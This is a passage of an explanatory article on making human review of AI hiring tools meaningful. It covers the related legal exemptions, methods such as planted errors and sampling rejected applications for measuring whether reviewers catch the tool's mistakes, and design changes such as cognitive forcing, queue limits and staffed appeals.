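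California's definition of human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, to analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. Morgan, who read nothing, would not qualify. But if a reviewer does qualify, the employer doesn't have to give applicants the notice, access and opt-out rights in these rules.

New York City's Local Law 144 has a similar boundary. Employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates if they use a hiring tool that substantially assists or replaces their discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so when the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one of several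 equal factors can therefore conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

There is a reasonable case for such boundaries. If a recruiter really examines every application, the score does less harm, and the employer is already paying for protection the law would otherwise have to provide. An exemption also rewards employers for using human reviewers.

The exemption depends on how the employer describes its own process. The written policy may describe careful review even when recruiters have only 20 seconds per file. An employer that claims human involvement may also send applicants no notice about the tool, so those who could challenge the claim don't know there is anything to challenge.

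A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. In the worked case, reviewing every file properly takes 90 hours and a nominal review takes at most 10, so the nominal review saves at least 80 hours. At $40 an hour, about what Dell'Acqua's recruiters charged, that is at least $3,200. If there is a 1% chance that a regulator will examine the vacancy and penalise the employer, the penalty would have to exceed $320,000 to outweigh a $3,200 saving. At a 0.1% chance, it would have to exceed $3.2 million.

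This calculation leaves out damage to the employer's reputation, the cost of defending lawsuits and many employers' desire to obey the law. It also assumes that a regulator who investigated would recognise a nominal review. If the employer kept no record of reading times, the regulator might miss it, and the incentive would be even stronger.

Colorado's presumption gives employers less reason to claim a human review that didn't happen. Suppose an employer lists a recruiter as the reviewer of 1,800 files the recruiter never read. Because the recruiter saw the software's recommendations and the employer has no evidence of an independent review, it owes the same notices as an employer that admits it used software alone.

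But even with the presumption, employers may not pay for 90 hours of real review. They would have to keep evidence for every applicant, and could still fail to convince the Attorney General. Sending the notices and reconsidering the applicants who ask would probably take much less work, as it would in the UK. Both laws could therefore lead employers to replace a nominal review of everyone with a real review of the few people who request one. This would help those few, but qualified applicants who didn't ask would stay rejected.

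## How can an employer test whether its reviewers catch errors?

The rate at which reviewers override the tool doesn't by itself show whether they catch its mistakes, though an employer will probably look at it. In the worked case, a perfect reviewer has the same override rate as one who overrides 72 recommendations at random.

The employer can tell the two reviewers apart only if it knows which recommendations were wrong. Airport security has the same problem. An officer can stop a bag or let it through, and the bag may be dangerous or harmless. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* lists the four possible outcomes. The table applies these outcomes to the reviewers.

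| | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 72 | 3 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 69 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 | 69 |
| Correct recommendations accepted | 1,728 | 1,659 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 4% |

The catch rate isn't enough by itself either, because a reviewer who advanced all 1,800 applicants would also score 100%.

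An employer can observe its reviewers for a set period and measure whether they detect and override wrong outputs. A compliance checklist is weaker evidence. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of what one might ask, such as whether reviewers have had adequate training and know that they tend to trust software too much. An employer could tick both boxes even if its reviewers caught no errors. Langer and colleagues warn, however, that observing reviewers in this way is expensive and needs people trained in research methods. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for example after the tool or the staff change.

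An employer has at least five ways to measure its reviewers' work. The costs below are rough estimates for the worked case.

| Method | What the employer does | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes | Adds invented applicants with wrong recommendations and counts how many the reviewer advances | About 20 hours to write 60 applications | Reviewers may recognise them, or look harder because of them |
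| Blind second reading | Has someone judge a random sample without seeing the score or the reviewer's decision | 10 hours for 200 files | The second reader makes mistakes too |
| Sampling the turned-down pile | Rereads a random sample of the people the reviewer turned down | 10 hours for 200 files | Each sample contains few mistakes |
| Time per file | Takes it from the log | Almost nothing | An open file may be unread |
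| Override rate by hour, queue length and reviewer | Takes it from the log | Almost nothing | It can change for reasons unrelated to attention |

### Planting mistakes in the queue

In a planted-error test, the employer adds invented applicants who meet the job criteria but whom the tool recommends rejecting. A reviewer who examines one of these files properly should override the recommendation. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, lists a similar test, "mystery shopping exercises", as an option to consider. These exercises use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The toolkit doesn't specify a number of files or a pass mark.

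Suppose an employer plants 60 such files and the reviewer catches 18, a catch rate of 30%. Another 60 files might have given 14 or 22, so the employer needs a range as well as a single figure. A common way to calculate one is the Wilson score interval. For a catch rate p among n planted files, it runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 60, the interval is about 20% to 43%. The employer can be fairly confident that the reviewer misses more than half of mistakes like these, but can't tell whether the reviewer catches a quarter of them or two-fifths.

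In the worked case, catching 30% of the errors would be surprisingly good, since a reviewer who picks files at random can catch at most 11% on average. A reviewer who catches 30% must be reading faster without missing much, or must have a good idea of where the tool goes wrong.

Comparing two shifts takes more planted files than most employers would expect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each shift needs about

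n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates.

| Catch rate early in the day | Catch rate late in the day | Planted files needed in each shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 50% | 30% | 91 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 |

An employer that split its 60 planted files evenly between two shifts could reliably detect only a very large fall in the catch rate, from 50% to about 18%. If different people work the two shifts, the employer also can't separate the effect of the time of day from differences in the reviewers' ability.

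Planting all 60 files in one queue would distort the test. Of the queue's 1,860 recommendations, 132 would then be wrong, raising the share of mistakes from 4% to 7%, and people find targets more easily when they are more common. Planting six files in each of 10 similar queues would raise the share only to 4.3%, but the employer would have to wait for 10 vacancies to get a result.

### Protecting applicants and keeping the test secret

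The employer shouldn't plant errors by changing the recommendations for real applicants. If it switched 60 good applicants from "advance" to "turn down" and the reviewer caught 18, the other 42 would get rejection notices unless somebody stopped them.

Invented applicants avoid this danger, but someone outside the review team needs a list of them to remove them before any notices or interview invitations go out, so that none takes a real applicant's interview slot. The employer also has to leave them out of its hiring statistics. Real applicants still lose a little of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer can read 200 files properly and 60 of the 1,860 in the queue are invented, six or seven fewer real applicants get a proper reading.

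Reviewers should know that the employer plants files, but not which ones. They can spot a planted file if the CV is too perfect, the same fictional employer keeps appearing, or the applicant has no trace online. To make the mistakes more realistic, an employer can run invented applications through the tool and keep only those the tool wrongly recommends rejecting. The employer can also base the planted mistakes on ones the tool has made before.

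Before using the files, the employer should have several people confirm that each invented applicant meets the criteria. If it drops every file they disagree about, the test will contain only clear mistakes, and reviewers will probably do better on it than on real applications, where some mistakes are hard to judge.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have used planted images to test baggage screeners for years. Threat image projection systems insert pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into images of real passengers' bags. When a screener spots one, the machine displays a message that it was a test. Many countries require such systems.

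The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the system to monitor officers and help keep them "focused and attentive", according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office. Managers check the results every month, and officers who fall below a target must attend remedial training. The TSA also sends role players through checkpoints with prohibited items roughly 6,500 times a year, which tests the whole checkpoint as well as the person watching the screen.

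Planted images are useful only if screeners can't tell that they are planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 24% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They thought 26% showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images.

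The airport's screeners had caught 88% of its planted threats. If they recognised some of these threats because the images looked fake, 88% overstates the share of real weapons they would find. The study doesn't show how large this effect is. The raters had an hour's introduction to the flaws and could take their time, so they may have noticed problems that a busy screener would miss. When the researchers asked whether an image looked artificial in general, the raters said so for only 14% of the images.

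A flaw or an unrealistic situation appeared in 65% of the images with a threat placed on loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those with a threat placed in a bag. An employer could check its planted applications in the same way, by asking recruiters who are not taking the test to pick out the invented ones.

### Planted mistakes can change what reviewers notice

Laboratory experiments suggest that planted tests improve detection as well as measure it. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Each appeared in 10% of the ordinary searches. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra searches that always contained one of the two letters, students found 74% of the targets in the ordinary searches, up from 69%, without raising more false alarms.

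The students improved mainly at finding the kind of target that the researchers planted most often. In another experiment, some students saw planted searches for only one of the two letters. They got better at finding that letter, but neither better nor significantly worse at finding the other. The researchers also tracked eye movements and found that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often.

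Students also improved when nobody told them whether they had found the planted letter, so they probably improved mainly because the targets seemed more common. Feedback still seems worth giving, since students who received it did better overall.

These students were looking for simple shapes, while a recruiter has to interpret a work history. But if the effect carries over, an employer that plants only files from applicants with foreign licences will train its reviewers to look for foreign licences. Reviewers might then catch more of the planted files without getting any better at spotting applicants whose career breaks the tool misread. Planting a mixture of mistakes, in roughly the proportions the tool makes them, would reduce this problem.

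A temporary test can make ordinary review look better than it is, because reviewers may be more alert during the test. An employer that always keeps some planted files, with known errors, in the queue doesn't have this problem, because its reviewers are as alert on a normal day as during the test. An employer that plants files only temporarily could reread samples of rejected applications from weeks with and without them, to see whether reviewers missed fewer real errors during the test.

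*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the projection system, and screeners said the system made their work more engaging. But the TSA's own results are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how well its version works.

GAO found that incomplete and unreliable testing data limited the TSA's ability to evaluate its officers. Some airports had not sent complete planted-image results to the national database, which made it harder to use the results to improve training. The TSA issued new procedures in October 2016. A large employer could have the same problem if each office ran its own test and reported the results only when it had time.

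No published study appears to have planted wrong rejections in a working recruiter's queue. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on human oversight in general as conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks, and says research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

### Reading real applications again

Planted files show how reviewers handle mistakes that the employer thought of. To find the others, someone has to read real applications again.

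In a blind second reading, a second person judges a random sample of applications against the job criteria, without seeing the tool's score or the reviewer's decision. If they could see the score, they might follow it as the reviewer did, and their agreement would prove little. The sample should include applications where the reviewer overrode the tool, so the employer can count mistaken overrides too.

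This method gives a poor estimate of the catch rate when wrong recommendations are rare. A sample of 200 from the worked case takes 10 hours to read and contains about eight. If the reviewer caught one of the eight, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 2% to 47%.

An employer can learn more from the same 10 hours by checking all of the reviewer's overrides and sampling only from the applicants the reviewer turned down. Patel, for example, caught 8 mistakes and turned down the other 1,792 applicants. Suppose a second reader checks 200 of those 1,792 files at random and finds that 7 should have advanced. That suggests Patel missed about 63 mistakes in all, with a 95% interval of roughly 31 to 126. Patel's estimated catch rate is therefore 8 of about 71 mistakes, or 11%, with an interval of about 6% to 21%.

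Unlike a planted test, sampling the pile also helps real applicants, because the employer can reopen the seven applications. The employer should therefore take the sample before it sends rejection notices, or at least before it fills the job.

Employers can learn the most from checking rejected applications, because the ICO found that hiring managers often paid little attention to low-scoring candidates.

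A second reader who knows a weakness of the tool can look for mistakes more efficiently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical tool that rates recorded interviews from transcripts. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their ratings. An employer could reread every rejection based on a recording with poor sound. It would still need a random sample of the others, because a catch rate based only on the suspicious files wouldn't represent the full set.

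In IT Brew's *Three IT strategies for implementing AI hiring tools*, the consultant Patrice Williams-Lindo recommends auditing rejections with the four-fifths test, which compares the selection rates of different groups. If an employer hires 25 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, the women's rate is 80% of the men's, which just passes. The test can reveal a possible bias against women, but it doesn't show whether reviewers catch mistakes. If the 72 wrong rejections affected men and women at the same rate, a reviewer who caught none of them could still pass.

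### Deciding which rejections were wrong

An employer never learns how an applicant it turned down would have done in the job. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues list the later job performance of the people hired as an outcome to measure, but good performance among them doesn't show whether the employer rejected someone better.

In principle, an employer could test its reviewers by hiring some rejected applicants at random, but few employers would accept the cost. Even interviewing them would be inefficient. In the worked case, an employer that interviewed 50 randomly chosen rejected applicants would find about two suitable people.

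In practice, a "wrong" rejection has to mean one where a careful reader, applying the employer's criteria, would have advanced the applicant. A high catch rate therefore shows that reviewers apply the criteria well, but not that the criteria are good. If an employer requires a degree that the job doesn't need, a perfect reviewer will reject excellent applicants who lack one, and the test will count those rejections as correct.

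The careful reader also makes mistakes, and these have a large effect on the measured catch rate when wrong rejections are rare. Suppose the reader judges 95% of applications correctly and rereads 200 recommended rejections, of which 8 are wrong. On average, the reader marks 7.6 of the 8 as wrong, but also 9.6 of the 192 correct rejections, for a total of 17.2. A reviewer who made no mistakes would appear to have caught only 7.6 of those 17.2, or 44%.

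Using more readers can largely solve this, if they make their mistakes independently. If two people read each file, and a third decides the 19 or so on which they disagree, the perfect reviewer's apparent catch rate rises to about 85%. But this requires about 419 readings, or 21 hours at three minutes each. Readers may also make the same mistakes. If none of them knows that a foreign licence is valid, they will agree on the wrong answer.

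How well reviewers agree probably depends on what they are judging. The screeners in the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues agreed closely about how cluttered a bag was, with a reliability of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reliability was 0.04 when they judged whether a planted item looked distorted, partly because screeners hardly ever reported distortion, and when one did, the others usually hadn't noticed any. Recruiters would presumably agree more about whether someone has a required licence than about whether they show leadership potential.

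An employer should measure how often its readers agree with each other before using their judgements to assess reviewers. If the readers often disagree about leadership potential, for example, the criterion may be unclear, and reviewers can't be expected to apply it consistently either. Langer and colleagues make a similar point about fairness, which has several definitions that a decision can't always satisfy at once. An employer testing whether reviewers catch unfair decisions must therefore choose a definition before judging whether a reviewer missed an error.

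### Warning signs in the log

An employer can't tell from the log which decisions were wrong, but can use it to find out, with little effort, where to look more closely. The employer should look at how the time spent on each file varies, as well as the average. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on every file has the same average as one who spends three minutes on each of 200 files and skips the other 1,600, but the second reviewer's median time is zero.

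A falling override rate during the day can be a sign of tiredness, but only if the later files are similar to the earlier ones. If the tool lists applicants from the highest score to the lowest, the later files probably contain fewer good applicants, and even an alert reviewer would override fewer recommendations. Putting the files in random order removes this problem.

Override counts from a single day are too small to show whether a reviewer's performance changes over the day. At 180 files an hour, a reviewer might make seven overrides in the first hour and two in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. The employer would need to combine counts from many days, then use planted files to check whether the reviewer was missing more mistakes or making fewer unnecessary overrides.

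Comparing override rates in long and short queues has a similar problem. Popular jobs have longer queues, but they may also attract different applicants, and the tool may be more accurate for some jobs than others. If reviewers override the tool less often in long queues, the employer has reason to run a planted test in both kinds of queue, with the same invented applicants if the job is the same.

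### Comparing reviewers fairly

These results can easily mislead an employer that uses them to rank its reviewers. A catch rate, like a count of mistakes, makes the reviewer with the longest queue look worst. If two flawless reviewers each have 10 hours, enough to check 200 files chosen at random, the one with 300 files will catch 67% of the mistakes on average, and the one with 1,800 files only 11%.

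Individual scores would also be very imprecise. If a reviewer catches two of six planted files, the 95% confidence interval for that reviewer's catch rate runs from about 10% to 70%. Airports have much more data. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, the airport had shown each planted threat an average of 376 times in a year. Even so, an airport screener who scores low gets training and another test, and EU rules allow the screener to return to work after passing.

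Ranking would also give reviewers a reason to manipulate the test, by advancing every doubtful applicant or warning each other about planted files.

An employer can test whether one reviewer needs help by giving several reviewers the same files with planted errors, in queues of the same length and with the same time to read them. It can then repeat the test with a shorter queue. If all the reviewers catch most of the errors in the short queue but few in the long one, training one reviewer is unlikely to help much.

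## Which changes make human review work again?

If reviewers catch most planted errors in a short queue but few in a long one, the employer needs to change the work rather than the reviewers. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a nominal human in the loop is weak evidence unless people have the time, authority and information to correct the system. Most evidence on how to provide these comes from outside hiring. The costs below are therefore estimates for the worked case, in which one reviewer has 10 hours to check 1,800 recommended rejections, 72 of which are wrong.

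### Shorter queues and more reviewers

An employer could cap each reviewer's queue at 200 files, the number one person can read properly in 10 hours, and assign the rest to eight more reviewers. At $40 an hour, nine reviewers working 10 hours each would cost $3,600, compared with $400 for one.

More time helped in the alien experiment, but even the unhurried participants followed two in five bad recommendations. Mistakes were common in that task, while a recruiter with three minutes per file has to notice one mistake in every 25 files. The 90 hours of review give recruiters a chance to catch all 72 mistakes, but they will probably miss some.

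A cap also leaves open what happens to applicants beyond the limit. In one experiment in *Better Together*, the standard hiring procedure sent the recruiter thousands of applicants, and the researchers call some filtering by rules of thumb unavoidable. An employer could stop accepting applications once it has as many as it can read, but that would exclude people for applying late.

If the cap is too high, reviewers may hide the problem by working longer. Some graders in the workshops by Faas and colleagues felt so responsible for students' marks that they were willing to finish checking in their free time or at weekends.

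### Choosing which files a person reads

An employer that can't pay for 90 hours of review can choose the files that most need a reviewer. One grader in the workshops wanted to start with the marks the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most".

If the employer has found a weakness in the tool, that is a better guide to which files to review. In the earlier example, 80 files mention a foreign licence that the tool fails to recognise, and 48 of those applicants should have advanced. Reading those 80 files takes four hours and could recover up to 48 applicants, compared with about three from reading 80 files chosen at random.

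Software can also select files for human review by withholding a recommendation when it has too little evidence. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested this on 540 interview answers that a language model had written for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. For each of three criteria, the software judged whether an answer showed that the applicant met it, showed bad practice, or gave too little evidence to tell. The software separated the last two because an applicant who doesn't mention handling complaints hasn't shown that they handle them badly.

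The strictest version recommended advancing an applicant only if it found positive evidence for all three criteria, and rejecting the applicant if it found negative evidence for at least one. In both cases, it had to support the evidence with a quotation that appeared in the answer. Otherwise it withheld its recommendation. It also compared its recommendations for three wordings of the same answer, and withheld all three unless they matched.

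The table shows the results for the final 216 answers. The last column applies each version's share of withheld recommendations to the 1,800 files in the worked case, at three minutes per file.

| Version | Recommendations withheld | Other recommendations that disagreed with the reference answer | Reviewer hours in the worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 28.7% | 3 of 154 | 25.8 |
| Evidence check | 7.4% | 9 of 200 | 6.7 |
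| Evidence and quotation checks | 9.7% | 8 of 195 | 8.8 |
| Evidence, quotation and wording checks | 14.8% | 7 of 184 | 13.3 |

Two of the four versions would give the reviewer more than 10 hours of work. If an employer adopted either one without adding staff, the queue would be shorter but still too long to read.

The wording check withheld 11 of the software's recommendations, 10 of which agreed with the reference answer. In five cases, the software would have advanced the applicant on two wordings but made no recommendation on the third, so it withheld all three. The check did better in an earlier round, where 11 of the 26 recommendations it withheld disagreed with the reference. A random selection of 26 would have included three or four that disagreed.

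These results can't show how many real mistakes the method would catch, because Alsayed used no real applicants and the same family of models that wrote the answers also produced most of the reference judgements. A tool can also be confident but wrong: if its criteria don't recognise a foreign licence, it may find clear "evidence" against the applicant and never withhold its recommendation. The reviewer should therefore also read some randomly chosen files.

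Alsayed also warns that deferring a decision is not the same as effective human oversight. Someone must be responsible for reassessing the applicant and have a way to get more evidence, and people must be able to challenge a questionable judgement. Without these arrangements, deferral may just move the uncertainty to another part of the recruitment process. The study didn't test what happens after a deferral.

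In the worked case, the strictest version would defer about 267 applicants. Rereading their answers wouldn't help much if the answers lacked the necessary information. A five-minute phone call to each applicant might help, but the calls would take about 22 hours.

### Judging an applicant before seeing the score

The employer can hide the system's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, so that the recommendation doesn't influence it. Researchers call designs that interrupt automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing functions".

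*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs online with 199 participants. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The three designs made others decide first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to replace.

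| What participants saw | Correct, all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

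In the original study, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64, but were about as willing to use them. Later papers often go further and report that people disliked the designs that helped most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, describes the most effective designs as often frustrating, complex or cumbersome to users. Participants in the original study who most wanted to use a system tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so an employer that lets recruiters choose the screen they like best may get less careful review.

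Buçinca and colleagues also found that the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Showing only part of an answer may also make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting spelling and grammar. According to *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and even less when they saw complete solutions. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. A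 tool that highlights the relevant line of a CV could make checking easier, but it wouldn't help a reviewer notice a licence that the tool had missed.

For recruiters, a compulsory 30-second wait on each of the 1,800 files would take 15 hours, more than the total time available for review. Recording a quick judgement might take five seconds per file, or 2.5 hours in total, which would leave 15 seconds to read each file. The judgement would often be a guess, and in the face-matching experiment, people who had guessed were the most likely to switch to the software's wrong answer. If the reviewer reads only 200 files, but properly, recording all the judgements takes just 17 minutes in total.

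Hiding the score also achieves nothing if the reviewer knows that the tool has recommended rejecting everyone in the queue. The employer would have to mix in applicants the tool recommended advancing. Including 50 of them would add 2.5 hours of reading.

Recording a reviewer's first judgement also helps show whether the recommendation influenced them, which nobody can tell if they see the recommendation first and agree with it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on a different kind of work, collected workers' initial choices for this reason. An employer could use the same record to count how often reviewers abandon a correct judgement.

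### Making accepting and overriding equally easy

An employer can remove the extra work of overriding an automated decision or add the same work to accepting one. When the queue is long, the employer should almost always remove work. Replacing a 90-second override form with a five-second menu would save 1.7 hours for a reviewer who overrides all 72 mistakes. Requiring five more seconds for each of 1,728 acceptances would add 2.4 hours.

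*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists an extra click as one way to slow people down at important decisions and reduce their reliance on AI. But reviewers who have to make that click 1,800 times may start doing it out of habit. Making overrides easier also makes careless ones easier, so the employer can check a sample of overrides instead of asking reviewers to justify every one.

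Removing bulk acceptance prevents a reviewer from rejecting 50 people with one click, but it doesn't give the reviewer time to read all 50 files. Suppose Patel, the careful reviewer, has to accept each unread recommendation separately and spends two seconds on each. These clicks take about 54 minutes, so Patel reads 182 files instead of 200 and can find slightly fewer mistakes.

Patel therefore also needs the "not reviewed" option described earlier. In the workshops, two of the four groups of graders designed something related. Their screens had no accept or reject choice for each answer, only a button to finish the task, so that they would not end up marking every answer again. In hiring, the finish button should not reject everyone whose file is still unopened, because that would again accept the system's rejections in bulk.

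Faas and colleagues turned the graders' ideas into 12 design considerations, including manageable workloads, clear responsibilities and feedback on whether interventions make a difference. Some graders had felt useless, bored or tired while checking. One who concentrated on students the AI might wrongly fail had a better experience. A recruiter might also prefer looking for overlooked applicants over confirming rejections. But the workshops involved only 12 people and paper prototypes, so they can't show whether these designs would help reviewers catch more mistakes.

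### Training and warnings about bias

General warnings have not worked well in hiring experiments. The HR professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study discriminated even after the researchers told them which characteristics the tool favoured. There is also only weak evidence that taking an implicit association test helps.

In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues studied how people searched through applicants ranked by an AI. People who searched little tended to choose worse applicants. The researchers reminded some participants of their responsibility and told others about the AI's possible shortcomings. Neither message changed the relationship between how widely people searched and how well they chose.

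If an hour of training comes out of the 10-hour budget, the reviewer has time for 20 fewer proper readings, but can use the lesson for later vacancies too. In the worked case, 20 random files contain 0.8 mistakes on average, so the training must help the reviewer find at least one more mistake to make up for the lost readings. Teaching reviewers that the tool misreads foreign licences could easily do this. Telling them that AI can be biased probably wouldn't, because it doesn't help them decide which files to open.

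### Authority to stop the tool

Correcting the rule behind a bad recommendation may help dozens of applicants, whereas an override helps only one. The reviewer may be the first to notice a pattern of bad recommendations but have no power to act on it.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into checking individual outputs, monitoring the system over many cases, and enforcing legal or contractual duties. In their hiring example, they assign these jobs to a hiring manager, a technician and a compliance officer. The manager can ignore a score and assess the applicant independently, but only the technician and the compliance officer can stop the tool.

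Suppose a reviewer in the worked case reads files at random and pauses the tool after finding three applicants whose foreign licences it misread. The reviewer would need to read about 110 files on average, which takes 5.5 hours. Reading the 80 files that mention a foreign licence would take at most four more hours, so both steps fit into the 10 hours and could recover nearly all of those 48 applicants. Without the pause, 10 hours of random reading would find only about five of them.

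This works only when mistakes share a cause that the reviewer can recognise. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each file may never see the pattern. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, problems may go undetected because there are many applicants and little time. The hiring manager is also responsible for finishing quickly, which gives them a reason not to stop anything.

When the researchers filled in their template for the hiring example, they found that dividing the work between two designated overseers risked making it unclear who was responsible. The HR professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed were also unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. An employer could decide in advance to pause the tool after three confirmed mistakes with the same cause, and name the person who must respond, so that pausing it doesn't depend on a reviewer's courage.

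### Automating openly, with a staffed appeal

An employer can also admit that software makes the decision and have people reconsider it on request, which UK law now generally allows. At the earlier estimate of 10 minutes each, 90 appeals would take 15 hours.

Appeals may also be easier to review well. If 36 of the 72 wrongly rejected applicants are among the 90 who appeal, 40% of the appeals are justified. A reviewer who finds mistakes in 40% of files has more reason to stay alert than one who finds them in 4%. The applicant can also point out what the tool missed.

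This advantage disappears if qualified applicants don't appeal. They may not know how, may have accepted another job, or may assume the rejection was fair. An appeal also does little good if the vacancy has already been filled, so the employer needs to keep some interview places open. The person who hears the appeal should read the application before seeing the original score.

Employers could also let applicants choose human review before the tool assesses them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an experiment in which people compared hiring systems, treats this separately from review after a rejection. If 90 of the 1,800 applicants chose it, reading their files would take 4.5 hours. But they would choose before knowing whether the tool would make a mistake, so probably only three or four of them would need human review.

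### Two ways to spend 10 hours

An employer with 10 hours for review can have a reviewer look at every file for 20 seconds or read 200 chosen files for three minutes each. The employer can add appeals to either plan, but reading the 200 files already takes all 10 hours.

The table compares these options under invented assumptions. A reviewer spots 25% of the mistakes in 20 seconds and 80% in three minutes or on appeal. Reviewers wrongly override 10% of correct rejections when they hurry and 5% when they don't. Mistakes make up 12% of the chosen files, three times the average of 4%. Ninety people appeal, including a quarter of those still wrongly rejected, and each appeal takes 10 minutes.

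| Plan | Hours | Wrong rejections corrected | People still wrongly rejected | Unsuitable people advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds on every file | 10 | 18 | 54 | 173 |
| Three minutes on 200 random files | 10 | 6 | 66 | 10 |
| Three minutes on 200 chosen files | 10 | 19 | 53 | 9 |
| 100 chosen files and 30 of the 90 appeals | 10 | 14 | 58 | 6 |
| 200 chosen files and all 90 appeals | 25 | 30 | 42 | 13 |

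If the files are well chosen, the slower, more careful plan corrects about as many mistakes as the quick review and sends far fewer unsuitable people to the next stage, but with random files it corrects far fewer mistakes. Appeals add about 11 corrections to either plan if the employer can find another 15 hours. Within the original 10 hours, replacing half of the chosen files with appeals makes the result worse.

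The quick review's catch rate is the least certain assumption. If it is above 27%, the quick review corrects more mistakes than a review of the 200 chosen files. The earlier rough estimate from Dell'Acqua's experiment suggests that recruiters who spent about 20 seconds on short applications caught half of the tool's mistakes but changed about a fifth of its correct outputs. At those rates, the quick review would correct 36 wrong rejections but also advance about 346 unsuitable people. An employer can replace these guesses with its own figures by planting errors in both kinds of queue.

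The remaining mistakes also affect different people. After a quick review, the 54 wrongly rejected applicants may believe that someone considered them properly, and the log has the reviewer's name beside each rejection. If the reviewer reads only chosen files, most of the remaining mistakes affect applicants whose files nobody opened. These are likely to be people who had problems the employer didn't know to look for, or who didn't appeal. If the log marks their files as unread, it at least shows that the employer chose to let the software decide.
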